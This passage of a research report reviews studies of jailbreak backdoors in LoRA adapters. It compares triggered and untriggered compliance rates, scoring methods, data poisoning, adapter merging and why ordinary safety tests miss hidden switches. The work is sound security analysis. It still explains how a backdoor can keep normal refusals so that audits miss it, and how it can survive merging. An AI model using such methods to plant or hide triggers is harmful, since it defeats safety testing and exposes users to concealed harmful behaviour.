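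Their experiments mostly agree with the prediction. With BERT-large, an older language model that the team trained to classify sentences, LoRA did up to 30% better than full training at resisting backdoors on some tasks, and raising the rank reduced the advantage. But the gap was much smaller in the test closest to a jailbreak switch. The team planted three jailbreak backdoors in Llama-3.2-3B using each method:

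| Backdoor | Triggered compliance, full training | Triggered compliance, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 90.9% | 84.9% |
| Sleeper Agent | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| VPI | 86.9% | 84.9% |

These percentages are consistent with a test set of 99 requests, which would make the gaps six, four and two requests. All three favour LoRA, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. A backdoor that still unlocks about 85% of harmful requests would be useful to an attacker.

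Rank made a larger difference in Lelle's prompt-sorting adapters. With the same amount of backdoor training data, the trigger worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy at the advertised task, sorting ordinary prompts, was almost the same at all three ranks.

Choosing a low rank could help someone who trains an adapter on data they don't fully trust. It gives much less protection to someone who downloads a finished adapter, because the attacker chooses the rank and the training data, and can test the trigger before publishing the file. If the backdoor is weak at rank 8, the attacker can retrain it with more examples or a higher rank, and ranks of 16 and 32 are common enough not to look suspicious.

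## Does refusal stay intact when the trigger is absent?

An attacker who retrains an adapter to respond to a trigger must also preserve the base model's refusals when the trigger is absent, or an ordinary safety test will expose the adapter. Papers on backdoors usually report the triggered compliance rate first, but that rate doesn't measure whether the model still refuses without the trigger.

A triggered rate of 91%, for example, could come from a jailbreak switch or an openly uncensored adapter. The compliance gap, which is the triggered rate T minus the untriggered rate U, distinguishes the two. A switch might have a U of 9% and therefore a gap of 82 points, while an uncensored adapter would have a gap close to zero.

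The gap does not show whether the adapter damaged the model's ordinary refusals. Measuring that damage requires a third figure, B, the compliance rate of the base model without the adapter. The damage is U − B.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) planted a switch in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model then gave harmful answers to 63.3% of requests with the trigger and 4.2% without it. Cao and colleagues (2023) did the same to two Llama-2 chat models using QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory. In one test, the smaller model answered 94.7% of 300 harmful requests with the trigger and refused 96.7% without it.

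### The BackdoorLLM results

For their BackdoorLLM benchmark, Li and colleagues used LoRA to plant jailbreak backdoors in four chat models and tested each model with and without the trigger. The table gives their results for BadNets, the simplest of five kinds of backdoor, which uses a single word as the trigger. The rates are percentages and the gap is in percentage points.

| Base model | Original model, no trigger (B) | Backdoored, no trigger (U) | Backdoored, with trigger (T) | Compliance gap (T − U) |
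|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.53 | 9.09 | 90.91 | 81.82 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.05 | 35.40 | 87.88 | 52.48 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.12 | 36.72 | 86.87 | 50.15 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.47 | 57.92 | 89.80 | 31.88 |

The gap between triggered and untriggered rates ranges from 32 to 82 points across the four switches. The triggered rates alone don't show that some switches are better than others, because they vary by only about four points.

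Llama-2-13B-Chat still refuses reliably when the trigger is absent. It answered 9% of harmful requests, slightly less than the original model did, so a tester would have no reason to suspect the adapter. On Llama-2-7B-Chat the trigger works almost as well, but ordinary refusals look weaker, with U 14 points above B. A tester who compared the two versions would notice a problem but would probably blame careless training. The Llama-3 adapter did little damage to ordinary refusals. The gap between its triggered and untriggered rates is smaller mainly because the original model, by this benchmark's scoring, already answered a third of the requests.

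The original Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 84% of harmful requests, so it had little refusal behavior that could conceal a switch. The training data included examples of refusing, and the backdoored model refused more often than the original. An ordinary safety test would therefore have rated the backdoored version as safer, although a model that answers more than half of harmful requests would fail any serious audit.

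Although the gap on Mistral was small, the trigger removed roughly three-quarters of the backdoored model's refusals, cutting the refusal rate from about 42% to about 10%. It removed 90% of refusals on Llama-2-13B, 81% on Llama-2-7B and 79% on Llama-3. The share of refusals removed is a better measure of how reliably the trigger works than the gap, which better shows how much extra harm the trigger allows.

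The base model also seems to matter more than the kind of trigger. Across the five kinds of backdoor, including phrases and triggers split into several pieces, the gaps were 73 to 84 points on Llama-2-13B, 43 to 58 on Llama-2-7B, 41 to 56 on Llama-3 and 24 to 43 on Mistral.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the trigger alone acts as a jailbreak prompt by adding one to requests for the original models. Compliance rose by about 5 points on each Llama-2 model and fell slightly on the other two, so the adapters, rather than the trigger's wording, account for nearly all of the gaps in compliance.

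### How many requests are behind the percentages?

According to the paper's appendix, the jailbreak test used 120 requests, but the published rates fit 99 instead. A rate of 90.91% matches 90 requests out of 99, but would be 109.1 out of 120. The triggered rates for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3 match 87 and 86 out of 99. In *LoRAScan*, Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) later tested backdoors from the same benchmark on 495 jailbreak requests, 99 for each of five kinds.

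The rates for the original Llama-2 models seem to come from a much smaller test. They match 2 and 4 out of 19 requests without the trigger, and 3 and 5 out of 19 with it. A larger test could produce the same percentages only if all four counts happened to be multiples of the same number. A few other figures, including the original Llama-3 and Mistral rates, don't match a whole number of requests out of 19, 99 or 120.

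Small tests leave room for chance. If a model answers a share p of n randomly chosen requests, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For 90 out of 99, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points. The next table gives 95% intervals for the Llama-2 rates, calculated with Wilson's method, which is more accurate than the simple formula for small samples.

| BackdoorLLM rate | Likely count | 95% interval |
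|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, original | 2 of 19 | 3% to 31% |
| Llama-2-13B, untriggered | 9 of 99 | 5% to 16% |
| Llama-2-13B, triggered | 90 of 99 | 84% to 95% |
| Llama-2-7B, original | 4 of 19 | 9% to 43% |
| Llama-2-7B, untriggered | 35 of 99 | 27% to 45% |
| Llama-2-7B, triggered | 87 of 99 | 80% to 93% |

All four compliance gaps are too large to be due to chance. The margin of error is about 8 points either way for the gap on Llama-2-13B and 11 or 12 points for the others. The two-point difference between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3, however, could be due to chance.

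The comparison with the original models is much less certain. On Llama-2-7B, the rise from 21% to 35% is weak evidence of damage, because the original model's interval covers all but the top two percentage points of the backdoored model's interval. All five backdoors on that model had untriggered rates above 21%, but Li and colleagues compared them all with the same small baseline. If that baseline is too low by chance, all five comparisons are wrong. The apparent lack of damage on Llama-2-13B is uncertain for the same reason. If the original model's true rate were 3%, an untriggered rate of 9% would be a loss of refusals.

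These intervals account only for variation in the choice of test requests. They don't include variation from retraining the adapter from a different random start.

### What counts as an answer?

In describing their metrics, Li and colleagues name the attack success rate but do not specify what makes a jailbreak successful. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, repeated the jailbreak experiment on four models and counted every reply other than a refusal as a success. Researchers often apply such a rule by searching replies for stock refusal phrases. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it treats any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful help.

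Qi and colleagues found errors in both directions when they checked a keyword method against GPT-4 acting as a judge. When asked for a post promoting a guaranteed betting system, one model wrote about gambling responsibly instead. The reply contained no refusal phrase, so the keyword method marked it as harmful, but the judge gave it the lowest harmfulness score. Another reply gave full instructions for attacking a website and then added that such attacks are "illegal" and "unethical". The keyword method counted it as safe because of those two words, but the judge gave it the highest harmfulness score.

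In tests by Cao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 4.7% of 300 requests before any tampering and refused 85.3%. The other 10% of its replies did neither, so counting every non-refusal as harmful would have raised the rate to 14.7%. Such a count would have been even less accurate for an unsuccessful version of their GPT-3.5 backdoor, because the model responded to the trigger with an agreeable opening and no content after it.

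Scoring errors also change the compliance gap, in a way that simple algebra makes clear. Suppose a scorer misses a share a of the replies that really do comply, and wrongly counts a share b of the others as compliance. If the true rate is p, the measured rate is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Let a be the share of answers a scorer mislabels as refusals, and b the share of refusals it mislabels as answers. If a and b are the same with and without the trigger, the measured gap between the two answer rates is the true gap multiplied by (1 − a − b). For example, if a model answers 3% of requests without the trigger and 88% with it, a scorer with a = 0.05 and b = 0.20 would give rates of about 22% and 86%, shrinking the gap from 85 points to 64. Nearly all the error is in the untriggered rate, because the model refuses far more often without the trigger. A poor scorer can therefore make a well-hidden switch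 look like an adapter that damaged the model's refusals.

Something like this may have happened with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Li and colleagues report that the original model answered 21% of harmful requests from AdvBench. Cao and colleagues tested the same model on 300 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as judge, and it answered none. A true rate of 21% would have produced about 63 answers. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, even with a baseline of 19 requests. Different scoring is the most likely cause, but the two teams may also have formatted the prompts differently, and chat models can refuse less often when a prompt doesn't follow the layout they saw in training.

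A judge model reads the request and the reply together and grades whether the reply gives the help requested. This catches a harmful answer that comes with a disclaimer and excludes an agreeable but empty reply. But its grades also differ from people's. Four members of the Qi team graded 400 replies on a five-point scale and measured their agreement with GPT-4 using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.54 on the full scale and 0.79 when the team reduced the grades to harmful or not harmful.

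The second figure is good, though perhaps slightly better than it should be. In an earlier practice round, the graders had used GPT-4's reasoning to settle three of their seven serious disagreements, so they had some chance to learn the judge's standards.

The cutoff also affects the untriggered rate. Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rate counts only replies with the top score of 5, which means the model did everything the user asked. Replies that score 3 or 4 don't count, even though a 4 means the reply contained plainly prohibited material. A model whose refusals had partly weakened could therefore still have a low untriggered rate. So a difference of a few points between two papers with different judges is not evidence that one switch is better hidden than another.

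### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Three more recent papers report both rates. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, includes a jailbreak backdoor in a Llama model. For Makhlouf and colleagues, the table gives 100 minus their "clean accuracy", which in their jailbreak test is the percentage of untriggered harmful requests that the model refuses.

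| Measurement | Base model | Untriggered (%) | Triggered (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 96 | 96 |
| Obidov and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.6 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| Obidov and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.0 | 86.9 | 83.8 |
| Obidov and colleagues | OpenChat-3.5 | 4.0 | 86.5 | 82.4 |
| Obidov and colleagues | Vicuna-13B | 12.1 | 87.9 | 75.8 |
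| Obidov and colleagues | DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat | 24.7 | 85.9 | 61.2 |
| Makhlouf and colleagues | TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.3 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Makhlouf and colleagues | GPT-2 | 21.1 | 95.2 | 74.1 |
| Makhlouf and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 15.8 | 89.5 | 73.7 |
| Makhlouf and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 21.1 | 89.1 | 68.0 |

Obidov and colleagues provide the most useful figures for adapters. They tested five jailbreak adapters for each base model, and their standard errors are all below 2 percentage points. Those errors may be somewhat too small, because the 495 replies are not independent if the five adapters received the same 99 requests. The triggered rates for their five models differ by no more than about two points, while the untriggered rates range from under 3% to nearly 25%.

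They attribute the high untriggered rates of DeepSeek and Vicuna to weak safety training in the base models. That is plausible, but ruling out damage from the adapters would require testing the same models without them.

Several teams have measured the same base models with backdoors from the same benchmark, and their rates agree well with the trigger present but differ widely without it. For Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues found 88% with the trigger and 35% without it, Makhlouf and colleagues found 89% and 16%, and Obidov and colleagues found 87% and 3%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct the untriggered rate is 37% in one paper and 3% in another, and on Mistral-7B it is 58% in one and 21% in another. The backdoors were not identical, since Obidov and colleagues averaged over five kinds, but on the two Llama models none of Li and colleagues' five kinds had an untriggered rate close to 3%.

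Miscounted refusals would produce this pattern. If a scorer miscounted 30% of refusals as answers, the 3% untriggered rate that Obidov and colleagues found for Llama-2-7B would become about 32%, while their triggered rate would rise by only 4 points. The low untriggered rates are probably more accurate for the two Llama models, because Cao and colleagues, using their judge, also found that a backdoored Llama-2-7B refused nearly everything without its trigger. No such cross-check exists for Mistral.

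Makhlouf and colleagues compared TinyLlama with Llama-2-7B and suggest that backdoors may be more effective but less stealthy in larger models. Their evidence is weak, because the two models differ in much more than size. The Llama-2 figures also match 17 and 3 requests out of 19, so a single request moves a rate by 5 percentage points. In BackdoorLLM, by contrast, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 hid its backdoors better than the 7-billion-parameter one. Makhlouf and colleagues also tested GPT-2, an older text predictor with no safety training, so the refusals it gave without the trigger must have come from the same fine-tuning that planted the backdoor.

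The measured refusal rate also depends on which requests are tested. Cao and colleagues trained their backdoors on requests from AdvBench, then tested them on other AdvBench requests and on 50 requests from a competition. Without its trigger, one backdoored Llama-2-13B model refused 91% of the AdvBench requests but only 68% of the competition ones, compared with 98% for the original model. The margin of error with 50 requests is about 13 points, too small to explain the drop. The training had preserved refusals better for requests similar to the training examples, so a test with only AdvBench requests would have missed most of the drop in refusals.

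### The poisoned-sample study

Souly and colleagues report the sharpest difference between replies with and without the trigger. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed, and used GPT-4o to classify the replies as compliance or refusal. One model that they examined closely complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused every one when it was absent. They do not describe the training as LoRA, so the result is only indirect evidence about adapters.

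They also tested requests containing a phrase that resembles the trigger but is not the same, a condition most papers leave out. The model still refused 93% of those requests, slightly less than when the request contained nothing like the trigger. Lelle's prompt-sorting adapters were much less precise, and some responded to lookalike phrases most of the time.

Refusals stayed intact, but the model's other behaviour changed. XSTest is a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to "kill" a computer process. On 100 of these questions, the original model refused 6% and the backdoored model refused 39%. Accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%. A careful user might notice either change, but neither would point to a backdoor, because a comparison model fine-tuned without poisoned examples also refused more XSTest questions (29%) and scored lower in science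 (50%). Part of the fall in science came from the answer format, since the fine-tuned models often explained an answer when the test required a single letter.

Souly and colleagues' main finding is that the success of a backdoor depends far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large datasets hard to poison. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The same was true of the jailbreak backdoor in fine-tuning, where a hundredfold increase in clean data hardly changed how often the model complied when the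 trigger was present.

This matters little to an attacker who trains the adapter personally, because they can use as many poisoned examples as they need. It matters more to honest adapter makers who collect training data from strangers. A small number of planted examples could give their adapter a switch they don't know about, and adding more clean data would not reliably dilute it. However, Souly and colleagues' training data also contained harmful requests paired with refusals, which an ordinary medical or coding dataset may lack. Without such pairs, the planted examples might weaken refusals even when the trigger is absent, and the maker would be more likely to notice the problem before publishing the file.

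## What have experiments with shared and merged adapters shown?

An adapter has to be useful for people to download it, and they may then merge it with another adapter or attach it to a model it was not made for. Two papers by overlapping teams, *LoRA-as-an-Attack!* (2024) and *LoRATK* (2025), tested whether a backdoor still works afterward, and both found that it often does. However, *LoRA-as-an-Attack!* did not plant any jailbreaks. *LoRATK* did, but it does not report how those adapters respond to harmful requests without the trigger, so neither paper demonstrates a hidden jailbreak switch in a useful adapter.

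### Planted names and opinions in 2024

Liu and colleagues built backdoored coding and maths adapters for Llama-2-7B that made the model insert a company name or write negatively about a politician. The adapters kept their advertised skills. The two backdoored maths adapters scored 0.293 and 0.299 on the maths test, just below the clean adapter's 0.302.

The team then merged adapters, as a user might do to get two skills from one file. Write A₁ and B₁ for the matrices of one adapter and A₂ and B₂ for those of the other. The merged model is

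W′ = W + (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ are the two original corrections. The last two terms are by-products that nobody trained. If A acts as a set of detectors and B as a set of pushes, as in the toy model, then B₁A₂ connects the second adapter's detectors to the first adapter's pushes. The backdoor's correction is present in full, so a backdoor can survive merging. The backdoor can also fail, because the extra terms change what later layers receive, and its detectors in those layers were trained on different inputs.

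The next table shows how well the two behaviours persisted after merging and after a move to Llama-2-chat, the version of the model trained for conversation and safety. A lower positivity score means a stronger negative tone.

| Backdoored adapter | Positivity with a clean adapter | Positivity with the backdoor | Answers with the planted name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, alone | 76 | 32 | 92.5% |
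| Coding, alone | 73 | 30 | 85% |
| Maths, merged with clean coding | 78 | 45 | 80% |
| Coding, merged with clean maths | 78 | 60 | 55% |
| Maths, on Llama-2-chat | 75 | 54 | 60% |
| Coding, on Llama-2-chat | 73 | 59 | 15% |

Merging weakened the backdoors but did not remove them. The merged adapters also made Llama-2-7B better at maths and coding. They scored between 0.305 and 0.312 in maths and between 0.198 and 0.208 in coding, slightly below a merger of two clean adapters (0.314 and 0.228).

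In a separate experiment, the team trained an adapter on the hidden behaviour alone and merged it into a clean maths adapter. The merged adapter planted the name in 90% of answers and kept its maths score. The negative tone came through less strongly, with a positivity of 51. (The paper's discussion of the maths and coding merger repeats these two figures, but its table gives the figures shown above.) An attacker could therefore train a backdoor once and add it to other people's adapters, which became the main idea of *LoRATK*.

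On Llama-2-chat, the clean maths adapter still improved the model's maths score, from 0.284 to 0.307, and its backdoored version planted the name in 60% of answers. The clean coding adapter gave no benefit (0.124, against 0.138 without it), and the backdoor in its backdoored version mostly stopped working too. All the planted-name rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test of 40 questions. If so, the 95% intervals are roughly 45% to 74% for the maths adapter and 7% to 29% for the coding adapter, so the difference is probably real. It would make sense for a backdoor to transfer when the adapter's skill does, but two adapters are too few to establish a rule.

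Whether a backdoor transfers between models matters because users often attach adapters to the wrong model, as the mismatches found by Aharon and colleagues suggest. Liu and colleagues emphasise that the backdoor worked even on a strongly safety-trained model. This is little evidence about jailbreaks, however, because safety training does not teach a model to avoid mentioning a company. A jailbreak backdoor made for plain Llama-2-7B would be harder to transfer to a safety-trained model, because plain Llama-2-7B has had no safety training and the adapter would have been trained against few refusals.

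### The design of LoRATK

The 2025 experiments by Liu and colleagues used the chat models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The team trained task adapters for commonsense reasoning, medical exam questions and short programming problems. There were ten tests in all, eight of them for commonsense reasoning. The team ran only the medical and programming tests on Qwen.

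Each adapter came in five layouts, which differ in the matrices the adapter changes. The smallest layouts change two attention matrices, and the largest changes all four attention matrices and the feed-forward layers. The largest was also the most common among public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used by 558 of the 796 LoRA adapters the team counted.

The team planted three behaviours. When the trigger was present, the model would answer a harmful request, insult the user, or refuse a harmless request. This report calls the last behaviour, the reverse of a jailbreak, needless refusal. The triggers were three phrases, used either one at a time or all together.

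There were also three ways of making a backdoored adapter:

- Joint training teaches the task and the backdoor at the same time.
- Two-step training takes a finished task adapter and trains it further on the backdoor alone.
- Merging combines a task adapter with a separately trained backdoor adapter.

The team ran each experiment only once, so small differences between adapters may be due to chance.

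### Task skill alongside refusal removal

Joint training gave the clearest evidence that one adapter can both improve a model and make it answer harmful requests. These results are for jailbreak adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with one trigger phrase per request. The task score is the average percentage correct over the eight commonsense tests. Without an adapter, the model scored 70.38.

| Matrices the adapter changes | Task score, clean adapter | Task score, jailbreak adapter | Triggered compliance rate (%) |
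|---|---|---|---|
| Q, V | 87.55 | 87.61 | 100 |
| Q, K | 86.71 | 87.00 | 100 |
| Q, K, V | 87.37 | 87.40 | 100 |
| Q, K, V, O | 88.23 | 87.85 | 98.99 |
| Q, K, V, O and feed-forward | 87.79 | 87.44 | 97.98 |

The jailbreak adapters never scored more than 0.4 points below the clean ones, and three of the five scored slightly higher. On medical questions, jointly trained adapters scored 64.9%, compared with 65.0% for clean ones, though the paper gives only an average over the three planted behaviours.

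On programming, by contrast, the clean adapters solved 43.7% of the problems and the jointly trained ones only 16.9%, again averaged over the three behaviours. This average doesn't show whether the jailbreak adapters got worse at programming. They could have scored as well as the clean ones if the other two kinds had scored about 3% each.

That possibility is realistic, because the same thing happened in two-step training on the commonsense tasks. The jailbreak adapters still averaged 86% across the five layouts, while those with the insult backdoor averaged 27% and those with needless refusal 11%. In some layouts the insult and refusal adapters scored zero or almost zero, even though one of the eight tests has only yes-or-no questions, which a model could get right half the time by guessing.

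A score of zero suggests that those models had stopped answering the questions. The commonsense questions contained no trigger, so the insults and refusals had most likely spread to ordinary prompts. Two-step training gave the adapter no fresh examples of normal answers without the trigger, whereas joint training included them in the task data, and its scores stayed above 87%.

For insults and needless refusals, the task score is therefore also a rough test of whether the backdoor stays off without its trigger. It can't test this for jailbreaking, because a model that has lost all its refusals still answers commonsense questions normally. A high task score is equally consistent with an adapter that hides a jailbreak switch and one that is openly uncensored.

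### Which behaviours survived merging?

The simplest merger in *LoRATK* combines a task adapter with a backdoor adapter of the same layout by adding only their two original corrections, without the by-product terms in the 2024 formula. The next table shows how often each behaviour appeared with its trigger when the task adapter was for commonsense reasoning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Matrices both adapters change | Jailbreaking (%) | Insults (%) | Needless refusal (%) |
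|---|---|---|---|
| Q, V | 100 | 11 | 14.5 |
| Q, K | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Q, K, V | 100 | 4.5 | 24 |
| Q, K, V, O | 100 | 96 | 93.5 |
| Q, K, V, O and feed-forward | 100 | 42 | 42.5 |

The merged jailbreak adapters kept most of their commonsense skill, scoring between 0.5 and 4.7 points below the clean adapters. A summary table in the paper gives slightly different averages over the layouts (98% for jailbreaking, 28% for insults and 41% for needless refusal), but it also shows that jailbreaking nearly always survived and the other two behaviours usually didn't.

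Merging was less successful with the programming adapters on Llama. In the layout with Q and V, the merged adapters solved an average of 4.2% of the problems, compared with 43.2% for the clean adapter. That average covers three kinds of adapter, so the jailbreak adapter could have solved at most 12.6%, and a user would soon have noticed that it was bad at programming. In the largest layout, the merged adapters averaged 41.9%, compared with 45.8% for the clean one, and the planted behaviours worked 99% of the time. An attacker can therefore sometimes get a useful adapter with a working backdoor from a simple merger, depending on the task and the layout.

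Liu and colleagues also tried more elaborate mergers. On Llama's commonsense tasks, those that put the backdoor only in the feed-forward layers scored about three points below the clean adapters, and the backdoor worked about 96% of the time. They also merged a backdoor into an adapter that imitates a television character, because role-playing is one of the uses that worry them most. The simple merger cut the role-playing score from 26.8 to 24.1, and the backdoor worked 81% of the time.

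### Why did jailbreaking survive so well?

Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how varied the answers in the training data were. The benchmark data for insults and needless refusals used the same reply every time, while each harmful request in the jailbreak data had its own answer. They suspect that a backdoor with a fixed reply is unusually easy to lose during merging because chat models don't normally learn from identical replies.

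To test this, they replaced the fixed replies with varied ones. After the simple merger, insults worked 28% of the time instead of 0.6%, and needless refusals 41% instead of 7%. Variety therefore seems to help, but it can't be the whole explanation, because even with varied replies both behaviours worked far less often than jailbreaking, and only 1% of the time in the layout with Q and K.

Another explanation is that jailbreaking was an easier test to pass. The paper scores it by "reverse exact match", which in practice counts a reply as a success unless it matches a known refusal. A merged model has to produce an insult to pass the insult test, but it can pass the jailbreak test just by not refusing, which might happen even if the trigger no longer has any effect. The result for Q and K fits this explanation well. That merger almost completely disabled the triggers for the other two behaviours,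 yet the model complied with every harmful request.

The Mistral results support the same conclusion. Several merged adapters for that model have an average success rate of exactly 33.33% over the three behaviours, as they would if the rate were 100% for jailbreaking and zero for the other two. A high jailbreak rate on Mistral also means little, because the model refused few requests to begin with in the tests by Li and colleagues.

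In *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70b*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed the model's refusals for less than $200, without using a trigger. They did this deliberately, but fine-tuning also damages safety by accident often enough that other researchers have designed training methods to prevent it. One is *SaLoRA* (2025), which adds a fixed safety component to the adapter during training.

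This second explanation does not extend to all further training, since learning medicine or programming evidently did not remove Qwen's refusals. In the *LoRATK* mergers of medical and programming adapters for Qwen where the backdoor failed, the average success rate never exceeded about 1.5%. Even if every one of those successes was a jailbreak, the models answered fewer than 5% of harmful requests.

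### The comparison that LoRATK leaves out

Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on LLMs*. They trained adapters for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tested the same harmful requests with and without the trigger. Their triggers included the two arrangements from *LoRATK*, one phrase at a time and several together. The table gives the percentage of requests the models complied with, measured by checking replies for refusal phrases.

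| Training data | Llama, no trigger | Llama, with trigger | Qwen, no trigger | Qwen, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless examples only | 9.2 | – | 3.3 | – |
| With a backdoor, one phrase at a time | 91.7 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 88.3 |
| With a backdoor, several phrases together | 90.8 | 90.8 | 89.2 | 91.7 |

The models complied just as often without the trigger as with it, so the adapters were in effect openly uncensored, even though the triggered rates alone make them look like effective switches. Three other kinds of backdoor gave much the same result. When Kong and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, the rates for backdoored models fell to between 63% and 77%, but the largest compliance gap was still 10 points.

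The first row shows that, at least for these two models, training on only harmless examples left most refusals in place. Adding harmful requests with harmful answers removed them. Even when those made up a very small share of the data, the models answered more than 70% of harmful requests without a trigger.

Differences in training data probably explain why this seems to contradict the large compliance gaps that Li and colleagues found on similar models. Li and colleagues paired untriggered harmful requests with refusals, whereas Kong and colleagues describe the rest of their training data as ordinary harmless questions and answers. Kong and colleagues also had an interest in showing that earlier backdoors were easy to notice, because their paper proposes a replacement. That replacement did produce a large gap, so their criticism applies to how people train these backdoors and does not show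 that hidden switches are impossible.

*LoRATK* doesn't report how often a jailbreak adapter complies with harmful requests when the trigger is absent. It measures only task performance and backdoor performance. The original model and the clean task adapters have no backdoor scores, so the paper also doesn't show how many harmful requests they would have answered. The closest it comes to an untriggered test is a separate test with incomplete triggers, which covers only insults and needless refusals.

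Liu and colleagues treat a preserved task score as a sign that the backdoor is hard to notice. That is reasonable for a backdoor that produces insults, because insults that appeared without the trigger would lower the score. For a jailbreak, a preserved score shows only that the adapter is useful, and an inspector might still have found the problem immediately by asking the model a few harmful questions.

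The jailbreak adapters in *LoRATK* were probably closer to openly uncensored adapters than to hidden switches. The paper's description of its training data mentions no harmful requests paired with refusals, and in experiments by Kong and colleagues, adapters trained without such pairs tended to comply even when the trigger was absent. But the *LoRATK* team took its jailbreak data from the benchmark by Li and colleagues, who did use such pairs, and may have included them without saying so. In that case, the adapters could have complied much more often with the trigger than without it. The team could have found out by running the same harmful requests without the trigger.

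Obidov and colleagues measured jailbreak adapters with gaps of more than 80 points on three models, so a small file can certainly hold a well-hidden switch. *LoRATK* does not establish whether that gap persists when the same file also has to improve the model at a task, or after someone merges it with another adapter.

### JailbreakLoRA and later work

Wei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakLoRA*, address the first of those problems, combining several useful skills with triggered refusal removal in one adapter. They argue that the two goals tend to interfere with each other during training, and their method balances them. They report a 16.0% higher attack success rate and 16.5% better task performance on average than earlier attacks that use adapters. An earlier workshop version reported gains of 10% and 20%. Neither abstract makes clear whether these are percentage points or relative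 improvements.

The interference they describe is hard to see in the commonsense results from *LoRATK*, where joint training barely lowered the jailbreak adapters' scores. The drop in programming scores would be better evidence of interference if it also occurred in the jailbreak adapters. How much performance an attacker has to sacrifice probably depends on the skill being trained, and a multiple-choice test may be too easy to reveal the loss.

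The abstract of *JailbreakLoRA* doesn't report how often the model complies with harmful requests when the trigger is absent. A master's student's slides about the paper, 满 (2026), *基于大模型微调的后门攻击* ("Backdoor attacks based on fine-tuning large models"), list two metrics, attack success rate and exact match on the useful tasks. Neither would show whether the model still refuses without the trigger. According to the slides, the training discourages the model from opening with agreement when the trigger is absent. This should help preserve refusals and goes further than anything *LoRATK* describes, but it is a training goal, not a measurement of the finished adapter.

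The slides offer some reassurance about the triggered results. 满 reports that the team checked whether the model's replies were harmful or only repeated the agreeable opening it had learned. An unsuccessful backdoor from Cao and colleagues had only repeated the opening.

Merging also allows an attack that needs no trigger phrase. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes adapters that leave refusals intact when tested one at a time but remove them when merged, so the merged model answers plainly worded harmful requests. A user who tests each adapter separately would miss the problem but could find it by asking the merged model a few harmful questions.

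## Why do ordinary safety tests miss the switch, and can better questions find it?

An ordinary safety test finds a jailbreak switch only if one of its prompts happens to contain the trigger or something close enough to set it off.

Suppose that a share p of the prompts a tester might write would activate the switch, and that the tester tries n of them at random. Each prompt misses with probability 1 − p, so the chance that at least one activates the switch is

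1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The shares in this table are invented, but they show how much depends on p.

| Share of prompts that activate the switch | Chance that 500 prompts include one | Prompts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | about 3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 99.3% | about 300 |

The top row overstates the tester's chances if only one exact phrase works. Many chat models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which gives over a billion possible two-token phrases and more than 10²² five-token ones. The bottom row is realistic only if the switch also responds to many related phrases, so whether questioning can work depends on how far the trigger generalises.

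Rerunning the same public list of harmful requests doesn't help, because the formula applies only to fresh prompts and a list without the trigger will miss it every time.

It is also easier to include the trigger in a test than to notice its effect. For the bottom row, suppose the model answers 3% of harmful requests without the trigger and 88% with it. Of 500 harmful requests, about five contain a working phrase. The model answers about four of those and about 15 of the others, for a total of 19. Without the trigger, the total would be about 15. Chance alone often moves such a total by four, so a tester who looks only at the total would see nothing wrong.

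The extra answers stand out only if the tester looks for what they have in common. One way is to take the wording around each answered request and put it before ten other harmful requests. For 19 answered requests, that means 190 more questions. If the model answers nine out of ten requests that follow the same phrase, this is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

All of this assumes that the tester runs the same model as the user, under the same conditions. *Colluding LoRA* shows that adapters can be harmless when tested alone and unsafe when combined. In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) made a model's hidden behaviour depend on the hardware it runs on, so a clean result on one machine may not hold on another. They demonstrated this with insecure code, not with refusals.

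### Which other phrases set off a backdoor?

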